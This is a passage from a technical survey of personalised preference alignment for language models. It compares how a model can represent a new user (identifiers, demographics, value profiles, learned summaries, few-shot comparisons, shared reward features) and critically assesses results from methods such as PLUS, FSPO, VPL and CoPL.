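A user-conditioned model can serve an unseen user only if it has learned in training how to respond to a representation like theirs. An age group or a sentence about someone's tastes can meet this condition because other people in the training data will have had similar ones, but an identifier can't because it is unique to one person. Even so, the age group or sentence may not predict well which answer the person would choose.

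For example, Ruth is 66 and is not in the training data. She has Tom's taste, so she picks the short necklace answer over the long one nine times out of ten, but most users her age have Ines's taste.

### Identifiers

The simplest way to tell a network who is asking is a one-hot vector, which has one position per training user and contains zeros except for a 1 in the position of the current user. The network multiplies this vector, $\mathbf{1}_u$, by a matrix $E$ with one column per user, which amounts to looking up a column:

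$$e_u = E\,\mathbf{1}_u = E_{:,u}$$

Training changes a user's column only when it processes one of that user's comparisons. If Ruth has a column, its gradient is always zero, so it keeps its starting values, which are usually random. Li and colleagues' per-user vectors in P-DPO have the same limitation, which is why Ruth would get the generic vector and the long answer. Writing the identifier into the prompt as text doesn't help, because the number 4172 contains no information about how user 4172 relates to user 4171.

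Attributes avoid this problem because people share them. Every comparison by a training user over 60 updates the weights that process "over 60", so those weights are already trained when Ruth arrives. A written description is even more flexible. A language model already relates "likes brevity" to "hates waffle", so it may respond sensibly to wording that wasn't in any training user's description.

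Identifiers work very well, though, for people in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individuals rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's identifier, four attributes (age, gender, race and education), or both. On new texts by raters it had seen in training, attributes improved the predictions a little and identifiers improved them much more. Adding attributes to the identifier did not improve them substantially further. For new raters, none of these additions improved predictions over the text alone by more than a negligible amount.

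### Demographic attributes

Identifiers failed for new raters, as expected, but so did attributes, even though they had helped with familiar raters. To explain this, Orlikowski and colleagues looked at who had benefited and found that it was mainly raters with a combination of attributes that nobody else had, so the attributes had worked as an identifier for them.

Unique combinations of demographic attributes arise easily. One of the five datasets comes from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), in which 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness. Its regression uses ten age bands, three genders and four racial groups, including the reference categories, which gives 120 possible combinations before counting education.

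Demographic effects in the same regression are small. Many are statistically significant, but the largest is 0.41 of a point on a five-point scale, for Hispanic or Latino raters, and being a woman changes the expected rating by 0.02. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that a linear regression on such variables explains less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements for many language tasks. At 10%, knowing all the variables reduces the typical prediction error by only about 5%, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$.

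In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), however, adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding both improved them by 22%. Given Orlikowski and colleagues' result, it is unclear how much of any such gain would remain for new raters.

A more basic limitation, which would remain even with perfect data, is that an attribute can make a model more accurate about a group but less accurate about some of its members. Suppose 80% of users over 60 are like Ines and the rest are like Tom. People over 60 then choose the long answer 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), against 66% for everyone. A model that knows Ruth's age will correctly learn the 74% figure, but its estimate of the chance that she picks the short answer will fall from 34% to 26%, further from the true figure of 90%.

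Ruth gets the long answer either way. An attribute changes the answer only in groups whose majority preference differs from the overall majority's. If 60% of users under 25 prefer the short answer, as Tom does, a model given their age will give all of them the short answer. Compared with a pooled model, this is better for that 60% and worse for the other 40%.

This is how stereotyping arises even when the group statistics are right, which they may not be. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a group label and exaggerate differences that real members of the group don't show. They consider it most defensible to use attributes to define a population and check how well a model serves it, rather than to assume what its members think. The labels can also be unreliable. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) uses a dataset in which some raters reported two different age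 groups, and in these cases it keeps the value each person gave most often.

### Stated preferences and values

The alternative is to ask Ruth what she likes. If she writes that she wants short answers, and the model has learned to follow such statements, the problem is solved. Questionnaires are less certain to help, because they only cover what their designers thought to ask. Participants in PRISM rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100, including factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness, but not length. The ratings may not distinguish people very well either. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes the answers of one participant who rated every quality at least 87.

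Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ask about values instead, using an established 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents compare that person with themselves. Their answers give scores on the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and care for others. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans and selected 152 whose profiles differed from one another as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

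Most values have no bearing on a given question, so the method first selects a few. For each value $v$, it multiplies the user's score $u_v$, measured relative to that user's own average, by a relevance score $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 that a language model assigns to the question:

$$s_v = u_v\, r_v$$

The two values with the highest $s_v$ become the targets. Suppose a user scores 1.2 on achievement, 0.4 on care for others and −0.5 on security, and asks whether to leave a safe job for a risky one. If the relevance scores are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.5. The prompt then instructs the model to favour achievement and care for others, and to give security less weight.

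Poole and Jahanbakhsh also trained one adapter per value with DPO, using pairs in which only one response expresses the value. Because the adapters are already trained, a new user only has to fill in a questionnaire. Training used none of the 152 profiles. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of numbers gives the rank correlation between the user's values and those that GPT-4o mini detected in the response, and the second gives GPT-4o's score for the quality of the reasoning.

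| What the model received | Match with user's values | Reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic attributes | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Values selected for the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation together made practically no difference. Selecting the relevant values worked better than listing all 19, and the pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model. The match was weakest for users who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the model's ordinary training already inclines it towards caution and concern for others.

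The experiment measures whether responses express the values named in the prompt, which is narrower than measuring preference. A high correlation therefore partly shows that the model follows instructions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately didn't ask the 152 people whether they liked the advice, because people's judgements of advice mix its values with its other qualities. When 51 other people rated responses on a six-point scale, they found the selected values only slightly stronger with the prompt (4.62) than without it (4.44).

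None of this would help Ruth with the necklace question, because none of the 19 values concerns the length of an answer. Her value profile might improve the advice she gets about changing jobs. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that someone who wants to influence her could also use the profile to write messages that she finds especially persuasive.

### Profiles inferred from a person's judgements

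A written profile can be inferred from a person's past ratings, which is useful when people don't know what they like or don't want to fill in a questionnaire. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) have a language model read these ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. They fine-tune a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description.

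They then measure how much each kind of representation contributes. Let $g(u)$ be the representation of user $u$, for instance a list of attributes or a profile. They train one model $p_g$ with this input and another, $p_\varnothing$, without it. The usable information in $g$ is the resulting drop in test loss:

$$I(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\varnothing(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_g(y \mid x, g(u))\big]$$

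Here $y$ is the user's rating of item $x$. The expectation is over raters who were not in either model's training data, so an attribute can't score well just by identifying individual raters.

On four large datasets, past ratings contained the most usable information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. Of the datasets that recorded demographics, only one, a survey of American political opinion, showed a substantial gain from them. Its attributes included political affiliation, which is close to being an opinion itself. This suggests that an attribute helps when it is very close to the judgement being predicted.

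Sorensen and colleagues also tried sorting people into a few shared profiles. For ratings of toxic language, two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as giving each person their own. One of the two described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to possible harm. With four profiles for the same data, each drew almost evenly on every demographic group. This is encouraging for someone like Ruth, because her own judgements would determine her group.

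It is unclear how far this applies to chatbot answers. PRISM was their only dataset about choosing between such answers, and its roughly 8,000 ratings were too few for a firm conclusion.

Several profiles can also fit the same judgements, and the writer of the profile has to guess which is right. If Ruth picks the short necklace answer, which says that the choice depends on the person, the writer might conclude that she likes brevity or that she likes to make up her own mind. If the writer wrongly settles on the second, she could get a long list of considerations next time. She could spot and correct that mistake in a written profile, but not in a vector of 4,096 numbers.

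### PLUS: training the summariser

A language model asked to summarise someone's history has no information about which details will matter later, but reinforcement learning can train it to select them. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) rewards a summariser according to how well a fixed model can use its summaries to predict what the user does. The summaries were 74% shorter than the histories and improved performance on 16 of 19 unseen tasks or datasets. PLUS, by Nam and colleagues, trains the predicting model together with the summariser.

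Each step starts with a user's history $c$ and one further comparison by the same user. The summariser writes a summary $s$, and the reward model scores both outputs with $s$ in its prompt. The summariser's reward is the log-probability that the reward model then gives to the user's actual choice:

$$R(s) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,s) - r(x,y_l,s)\big)$$

A vague summary that leaves the reward model's probability at 50% receives a reward of −0.69, while one that raises it to 90% receives −0.11. Nobody has to define a good summary in advance. Because a summary is a sequence of discrete words, the usual gradient can't pass through it, so Nam and colleagues use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The reward model then trains on the new summaries with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the cycle repeats. The summariser has 3 billion parameters, and the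 main reward model has half a billion.

On simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, the pooled reward model predicted 58% of choices. Accuracy rose to 60% with either summaries from an untrained summariser or the user's past comparisons in full. PLUS reached 69%, matching a reward model that was given the user's true preference. On a harder version with four qualities, PLUS reached 62%, compared with 54% for the pooled model and 71% for the model given the true preference.

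Training the summariser and reward model together was essential. Summaries by GPT-4o, a far larger model, gave only 59% on the two-quality data, even with a reward model trained to use them. One possible explanation is that joint training produces a shared code between the small summariser and its reward model. There were only two types of user, so a summary could work by indicating the type in any consistent wording, even if it described the user poorly. The published examples do, however, read like sensible descriptions.

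To test PLUS on new users, Nam and colleagues trained it on people who preferred either cats or dogs and tested it on people who preferred either birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 94% of their choices. Using each user's past comparisons in full instead of a summary gave 73%, and VPL, which represents the user as a vector, did no better than chance. An untrained summariser scored 86%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 8-point gain from training could be due to chance. The new users are also only mildly different from the training users, because a summary still only has to name the user's favourite animal.

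PRISM is a harder test. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of its participants, using three past examples as each user's history. They tested on new conversations by the same participants and on 308 people who were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| What the reward model received | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
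| Nothing about the user (pooled) | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| A vector inferred from past comparisons (VPL) | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past comparisons in full | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| The user's own survey ratings | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Summary, untrained summariser | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Summary, PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |

PLUS was the best of these for seen users but one of the worst for new users, and no representation beat the pooled model on new users. Another model without user information, which estimates how widely rewards vary, scored 65.3% on new users, higher than everything in the table. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the table doesn't prove that summaries do harm, but it gives no sign that they help with real people absent from training. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such varied users.

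They also report a much better result for the same 308 people. GPT-4o's answers beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time when it was given a PLUS summary of the user. But the judge was the reward model that takes users' survey ratings (the fourth row of the table), which predicts new users' choices correctly 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than a model that knows nothing about them. It could therefore favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with the user.

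A more direct check compares predictions with users' actual choices. A summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new users from 66% to 72%, but the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74% with or without one. A strong model seems able to predict many choices from the quality of the answers alone, which leaves less for a summary to add.

A single summary of a user may be too coarse, since Ruth might want short answers about gifts but detailed ones about her medication. *P-GenRM* describes a reward model that derives different personas and scoring rules for different situations. The model also groups users into prototypes, to help with new users who have given little feedback.

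### A million constructed users

If the obstacle is too few people, a much larger dataset might remove it. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) built AlignX, which has 1.3 million examples. More than 90% come from Reddit, where many people respond to the same post. A language model rated each response on 90 dimensions drawn from psychology, alignment research and social media interest tags. For each post, the team then took two clearly different responses and labelled one as preferred.

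The users in these examples are constructed, because Reddit's data doesn't show who would have preferred which response. The team assembled a persona to fit each designated preference. A persona can include responses to other posts that resemble the preferred one, similar pairs of responses, and a written description with details such as age, personality and interests. A language model writes that description after comparing the two responses that the trained model will later rank.

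Li, Guan and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, one that takes the persona directly in its prompt and one that works from an intermediate list of the dimensions on which the person wants more or less. On test examples built in the same way as the training data, the first version ranked the pair correctly 91% of the time when it received the written description, compared with 60% for past responses and 58% for past comparisons. They conclude that behaviour is harder to interpret than description. That may be true, but the description also contains hints about the answer, and nobody could write one like it for Ruth without already knowing which answer she would choose.

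Results on other datasets, which avoid this problem, are mixed. On PRISM, where the persona consists of a real person's other comparisons, the first version scored 77% after training on 7% of the data and 68% after training on all of it. Mistral 7B, with no training on AlignX, scored 67%. The second version scored only 56% with all the data, but it did best on a benchmark of opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, at 82%. None of these comparisons is with a pooled model trained on the same pairs. Li, Guan and colleagues observe that most PRISM choices seem to reflect widely shared values, such as friendliness, so a model could get better at predicting them without using the persona.

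They also fine-tuned the models on two new dimensions, humour and pragmatism. Starting from the AlignX models gave an accuracy of just under 54%, compared with 52% for ordinary Llama and 50% for guessing.

They also replaced the second version's inferred list of likes and dislikes with the correct one. Accuracy on the AlignX test rose from 71% to 91%, and they take this as evidence that the main difficulty is inferring preferences rather than acting on them. But the correct list comes from the same pair that the model has to rank, so the 91% probably overstates what even a perfect description of a real person could achieve.

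## Inferring a new user's preferences from a few comparisons

Ruth's age would mislead a model about which answer she prefers, and a questionnaire may not ask how long she likes answers to be. Her own choices are better evidence. If she compares a few pairs of answers, a model can use her choices to predict what she would choose next, but only if it has learned how to infer preferences from comparisons.

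### Each user as a task

Developers can train a model to infer a new user's preferences from a few comparisons by giving it the same task with users in the training data. For each user, they show the model a few of that user's comparisons as examples and train it to predict the others. The model can lower its loss to some extent by learning what most people like, but to lower it further, it has to use the examples. It can then use examples from a new user in the same way.

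This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Here each user is a task. With DPO, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{meta}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{C,\,(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w,C)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l,C)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the set of user $u$'s comparisons, $C$ is the handful that the model receives as examples, and $(x,y_w,y_l)$ is a different comparison by the same user. The log-ratio $\rho_\theta$ is the same as before, with $C$ as the user representation.

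The necklace example shows what a good inference looks like. In it, 30% of users share Tom's taste for short answers, and everybody follows their own taste nine times out of ten. Before Ruth has compared anything, the best estimate is a 34% chance that she picks a short answer. If she then picks a short answer over a long one, the chance that she shares Tom's taste rises from 30% to 79%, and the chance that she picks a short answer next time rises to 74%. A second short answer raises these figures to 97% and 88%. Two comparisons are enough here because there are only two kinds of user, and they tend to choose differently in both comparisons.

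The model needs more answers to distinguish more kinds of user. Singh and colleagues point out that $N$ binary answers can represent at most $2^N$ different users. Eight answers can separate 256 users at best, and fewer if people answer inconsistently. If people choose according to their taste nine times out of ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information, so eight answers can reliably separate only about 19 equally common kinds of user. Some of the questions that Singh and colleagues use, such as those about retirement, suit only people with a certain trait, so the questions also narrow down who is asking before the user has chosen anything.

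*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a toy problem whose ideal result can be calculated. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Half the users prefer the higher number, and the other half prefer the number closer to 0.5. The model turns each example into a vector, averages the vectors and passes the average through a second network, so it accepts any number of examples in any order. The two kinds of user disagree on half of all pairs. A single example from that half is enough to identify which kind a user is, and an example from the other half doesn't help distinguish them. The last column of the table follows from these facts.

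| Examples | Trained model's accuracy (%) | Perfect inference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

So the model does learn to infer, but it needs ten examples to get as far as perfect inference would with three.

A language model can do without a separate encoder, because it can read the examples in its prompt. Learning a task from the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to do this, with a loss like the one above. The model offers two answers to each prompt, the user picks one, and the comparison becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. Over 15 turns, the model earned more reward than a baseline that trained a separate model for each of three user groups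 and then searched among 100 blends of them. But this was another toy problem, with four possible actions instead of text. Each group ranked the actions in its own fixed order, so the model only had to recognise one of three orders, or a mixture of them.

### FSPO, step by step

FSPO applies the same idea to a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Singh and colleagues first fine-tune it to imitate preferred answers, with the user's examples already in the prompt. Then they repeat these steps:

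1. Pick a training user at random.
2. Draw a few of that user's comparisons, typically four or eight, as examples. The draw is different each time the user comes up.
3. Draw some of the same user's remaining comparisons for the model to predict.
4. Put the examples in the prompt before the new question, compute the loss on the held-out comparisons, and update the weights.

The loss can be DPO, but the main version uses a variant called IPO:

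$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w,C)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l,C)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

DPO would keep widening the margin on a pair that a user has judged only once, whereas IPO sets a target margin of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises the model for overshooting it. At the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005, the target is a difference of 100 between the two log-ratios. The DPO version won 81.3% of comparisons with the base model and the IPO version won 82.6%, so the choice made little difference.

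In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user from the examples, then answers with both in its prompt. To train this step, Singh and colleagues sample several descriptions and prefer the ones closest in meaning to the true description, which they have only because they invented the users. In one example, the user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who values long-term financial security. The model mentions sustainable financial planning but not her travel writing, and describes her as putting human connection, nature and personal growth ahead of material wealth. It then suggests that she volunteer in a community garden.

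The team used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. For the training to work, the data needed two properties, one of which was diversity. If the answers to a question are nearly identical, a choice between them reveals little about a user's taste, and if all users agree, the model can do well without reading the examples. Ordinary sampling from Llama gave answers with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. So the team first had a model list several viewpoints on each question, such as watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class for a question about learning to cook. They then used several different models to write one answer per viewpoint, which lowered the similarity to 0.71.

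The other property was consistency. The first personas had too little detail to settle many choices. A persona with no details about diet might prefer a vegan cake recipe on one question and a steakhouse on the next. Examples from such a user can't predict the held-out choices, so training on them teaches the model to ignore examples. Singh and colleagues had a language model go through pairs of answers and, wherever the persona didn't settle the choice, pick one at random and add a detail to the persona to justify it. The entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that is equivalent to going from picking the same answer 66% of the time to picking it 97% of the time. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because the model can only carry over to new users what users have in common.

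### What the examples added

The largest test used 1,500 invented personas, with held-out users and questions. A language model given each persona's full description judged the answers, and its choices may differ from a real person's. The table shows how often each model's answer beat the base model's.

| Model | Wins over the base model (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model with examples in its prompt | 63.2 |
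| Variational preference learning | 67.3 |
| IPO without the user's examples | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Base model with the persona's true description | 90.9 |

Ordinary IPO training, which uses no information about the user, accounts for 22.4 of the 32.6 percentage points by which FSPO's win rate exceeds 50%, or 69%. Some of that may come from learning the judge's general preferences, since a similar judge labelled the training data. If these win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, FSPO would beat the IPO model about 64% of the time in a direct comparison, or 78% with the written description. Information about the user therefore helps substantially, but less than the headline win rates suggest.

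The benefit also depends on having enough examples. FSPO outperformed the IPO model, which had no examples, only when it was given eight. With one, two and four examples, FSPO won 65.7%, 69.3% and 72.1% of the time, no better than the IPO model.

Singh and colleagues treat the last row as an upper limit, but the base model had no training on these questions. A trained model given the true description might well do better.

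They then tried FSPO on 50 real people. Each participant compared nine pairs of answers, which served as the examples, and then chose between two answers to each of 11 further questions. FSPO won 68.2% of its comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The team matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so those features don't explain the wins. But as with PPD, the model could have won by giving answers that people in general like better, since neither baseline had preference training on this dataset. In the synthetic test, IPO without any examples beat the base model 72.4% of the time, more often than FSPO did here. That IPO model, or FSPO with another participant's examples in the prompt, would have been a better baseline.

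### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL) leaves the inference to a separate encoder. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, first use a language model to turn each prompt and answer into a vector. From these the encoder infers a normal distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over the user's hidden vector $z$, and the reward model receives a $z$ drawn from it. Both parts train together on the loss

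$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VPL}} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal, $p(z)$. This penalty makes it more likely that a new user's vector is in a region where the reward model has had some training.

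The spread of $q$ indicates how uncertain the model still is about a user, while the fixed vectors in P-DPO give no measure of uncertainty. Comparisons don't determine a common scale for rewards, so one user's rewards can be much larger than another's, which makes it awkward to train a policy on them. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that output to others in the data, so every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count, but it averages over outputs for a single user, so a majority of users can't outvote the rest.

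The first results were very good. On simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, a version built on GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, against 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The test was favourable, though, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all types agree and drew each user's examples from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons. With a pool this small, an encoder can learn what each answer indicates about the user without learning to recognise tastes in general.

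Later tests were harder. Kim and Kim used four types of user, and *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) drew the examples from a pool of about 26,000 pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons by real people. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Test | Pooled | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Four types (Kim and Kim) | 57.1 | 57.0 |
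| Two types, new users (Choi and colleagues) | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Four types, new users (Choi and colleagues) | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| PRISM, new users (Cai and colleagues) | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| Reddit summaries, new users (Cai and colleagues) | 67.8 | 67.7 |

In Choi and colleagues' results for a model with 2 billion parameters, VPL no longer has an advantage over the pooled model on new users. With 7 billion parameters, it did better than the pooled model in some settings, by up to 1.5 points. In the synthetic test of FSPO, VPL did worse than IPO given no examples.

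Part of the explanation is the collapse that Kim and Kim found, in which the reward model ignores the hidden vector. They measure it by counting how many components of the vector vary between users. With four types of user, the count was zero in every run of VPL, and their swap-based remedy raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6%. Collapse can't be the full explanation, because a vector can vary between users and still barely help to predict their choices. With two types of user, 88% of the components varied in one setting, yet accuracy was only 0.1 points above the pooled model's. Training can also fail completely. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated robot tasks.

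### CoPL: borrowing from like-minded users

CoPL borrows from recommender systems, which suggest films to a person by finding others who liked the same ones. Choi and colleagues link each training user to the answers that user preferred or rejected. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates the vector of each user and each answer from the vectors of those linked to it, so information can pass between users who never judged the same pair. The inner product of user $u$'s vector and answer $y$'s vector, $s_{u,y}$, estimates how much $u$ likes $y$.

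These scores exist only for answers in the graph, so Choi and colleagues also train a reward model that reads text. It has one adapter that everybody uses and eight others, and a small network picks one of the eight according to the user's vector.

When Ruth arrives with a few comparisons, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{new}}$, CoPL looks up the seen users who preferred at least one of the answers she preferred. It checks how well each one's scores predict her choices and averages their vectors accordingly:

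$$\gamma_u = \sum_{(a \succ b)\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{new}}}\log\sigma(s_{u,a}-s_{u,b}), \qquad e_{\mathrm{new}} = \sum_u w_u\,e_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{\exp(\gamma_u/\kappa)}{\sum_{v}\exp(\gamma_{v}/\kappa)}$$

Here $e_u$ is a seen user's vector, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the average favours the best matches. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1, and one neighbour's scores give each of Ruth's choices a probability of 80%, while another's give each 40%. The first neighbour has twice the weight of the second after one choice, and 256 times the weight after eight. With $\kappa$ at 1, these weights are what Bayes' rule would give if Ruth had to share the taste of exactly one neighbour and all of them were equally likely beforehand. The calculation needs no training, so it takes very little computing.

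Choi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated training users and 100 new ones. With two types of user and eight answers each, CoPL predicted 63.9% of new users' choices, against 62.8% for the pooled model. With four types and 16 answers each, it predicted 61.6%, against 55.7% for the pooled model and 61.3% for a set of models that were given each user's type. A plain average of the neighbours' vectors scored 59.9%, so the weighting helped. Fitting a vector directly to the new user's answers scored 59.2%, probably because 16 answers were too few.

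Inferring users' preferences is not the main reason these accuracies look low. The network predicted 84% to 90% of seen users' held-out choices for answers in the graph, so it had learned their tastes quite well. Accuracy fell to 62% to 64% when the reward model had to judge new text. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small to pick up subtle differences between answers.

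CoPL's weakness is that Ruth has to judge answers that other people have already judged, as in a standard survey. If she only compares answers to her own questions, she has no neighbours in the graph.

### When inference fails

Examples help only if users differ on them. In the two-type test, the pooled model predicted 74.5% of choices on pairs where the types agree and 49.9% where they disagree. If Ruth's examples are all pairs where the types agree, perhaps because one answer in each was wrong, the model can't learn her taste from them. A developer can avoid this by choosing the questions. Poddar and colleagues pick the set whose answers should narrow down $z$ the most, and in simulated robot tasks this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. However, users have to answer the questions before they see any benefit.

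Inconsistent answers do more damage, because they can suggest the wrong preference. Ruth picks the long answer one time in ten. If she does so in her only example, the estimated chance that she shares Tom's taste falls from 30% to less than 5%, and she is worse off than if she had given no example. More examples make this less likely. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of each simulated user's answers, VPL still beat the pooled model, and it tolerated more noise when it had more examples from each user. With half the answers reversed, the examples contained no information and VPL did only as well as the pooled model.

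This raises a problem for FSPO's consistent personas. A model trained on users who follow their taste 97% of the time would learn to give a single answer too much weight. In the necklace example, it would estimate a 93% chance that Ruth shares Tom's taste after one short answer, when the right figure is 79%. Nobody seems to have measured whether FSPO gives too much weight to single answers from real people.

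Inference also gets worse the more new users differ from those in training. In another of Singh and colleagues' tests, the training users wanted film reviews that were positive or negative, or concise or verbose. FSPO with eight examples beat the base model 80.4% of the time for users like these, but 73.6% for new users who combined two of the traits, which is only a small departure from the training users. CoPL has a stricter limit, because an average of seen users' vectors can't represent a taste outside their range.

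The evidence from real people is mostly discouraging. In Cai and colleagues' tests, methods that work from a few examples did about as well as the pooled model on PRISM. The best of them gained 0.8 points on the Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons. Cai and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a few weights per user, gained about one point on PRISM. The exception is FSPO, which Singh and colleagues report predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, against 61.7% for IPO without examples. It's unclear why this gap is so much larger than those in other studies. PRISM participants rated several answers to the same prompt, so an example could share an answer with the choice the model has to predict, and partly reveal that choice.

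Average accuracy may also hide users whose preferences are inferred badly. Cai and colleagues found that for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and even their own method scored only 38%. But ranking users by their test results also selects those who scored low by chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

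## Shared reward features with a few weights per user

A simpler way to use Ruth's comparisons is to fit a few weights to them. One network, trained on everybody's comparisons, scores each answer on a set of features, and each user has one weight per feature. Once the network has learned the features from other people, adding Ruth only requires estimating her weights.

### Training features and weights together

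The reward is the inner product of a user's weights and an answer's features:

$$r(x,y,u) = w_u^{\top}\phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ on feature $k$, $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ values that feature, and $d$ is the number of features. A negative weight means the user dislikes the feature. Three research groups proposed essentially this design in 2025, under the names PReF, LoRe and the reward-feature model.

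Nobody has to define the features or ask users for their weights, because training learns both from the comparisons:

1. Replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs $d$ scores, and give each training user $d$ random weights.
2. Take one comparison by user $u$, score both outputs, and subtract the loser's scores from the winner's to get $\Delta\phi$.
3. Compute the margin $m = w_u^{\top}\Delta\phi$ and the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$.
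4. Adjust the user's weights and the network to reduce the loss, then move on to the next comparison.

The gradients for the last step are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_u} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\phi, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta\phi} = -\sigma(-m)\,w_u$$

The first moves the user's weights towards the features of the answer they chose. The second changes the features in the direction of the user's weights, which removes much of the conflict between Ines and Tom. Suppose a feature has a weight of −1 for Ines and +1 for Tom. When Ines picks the long answer, training lowers that answer's score on the feature relative to the short one's. Training makes the same change when Tom picks the short answer, so both users' comparisons help train the feature to measure brevity.

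Learned features are rarely this easy to interpret. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out that one can mix the features with any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the weights, and get the same rewards. So unless something else constrains the weights, a single learned feature needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. A model with too few features can't represent everyone, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many can turn into a set of separate models.

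### Adding a new user

For Ruth, the developer freezes $\phi$ and fits only $w$ to her $n$ comparisons:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma\big(w^{\top}\Delta\phi_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

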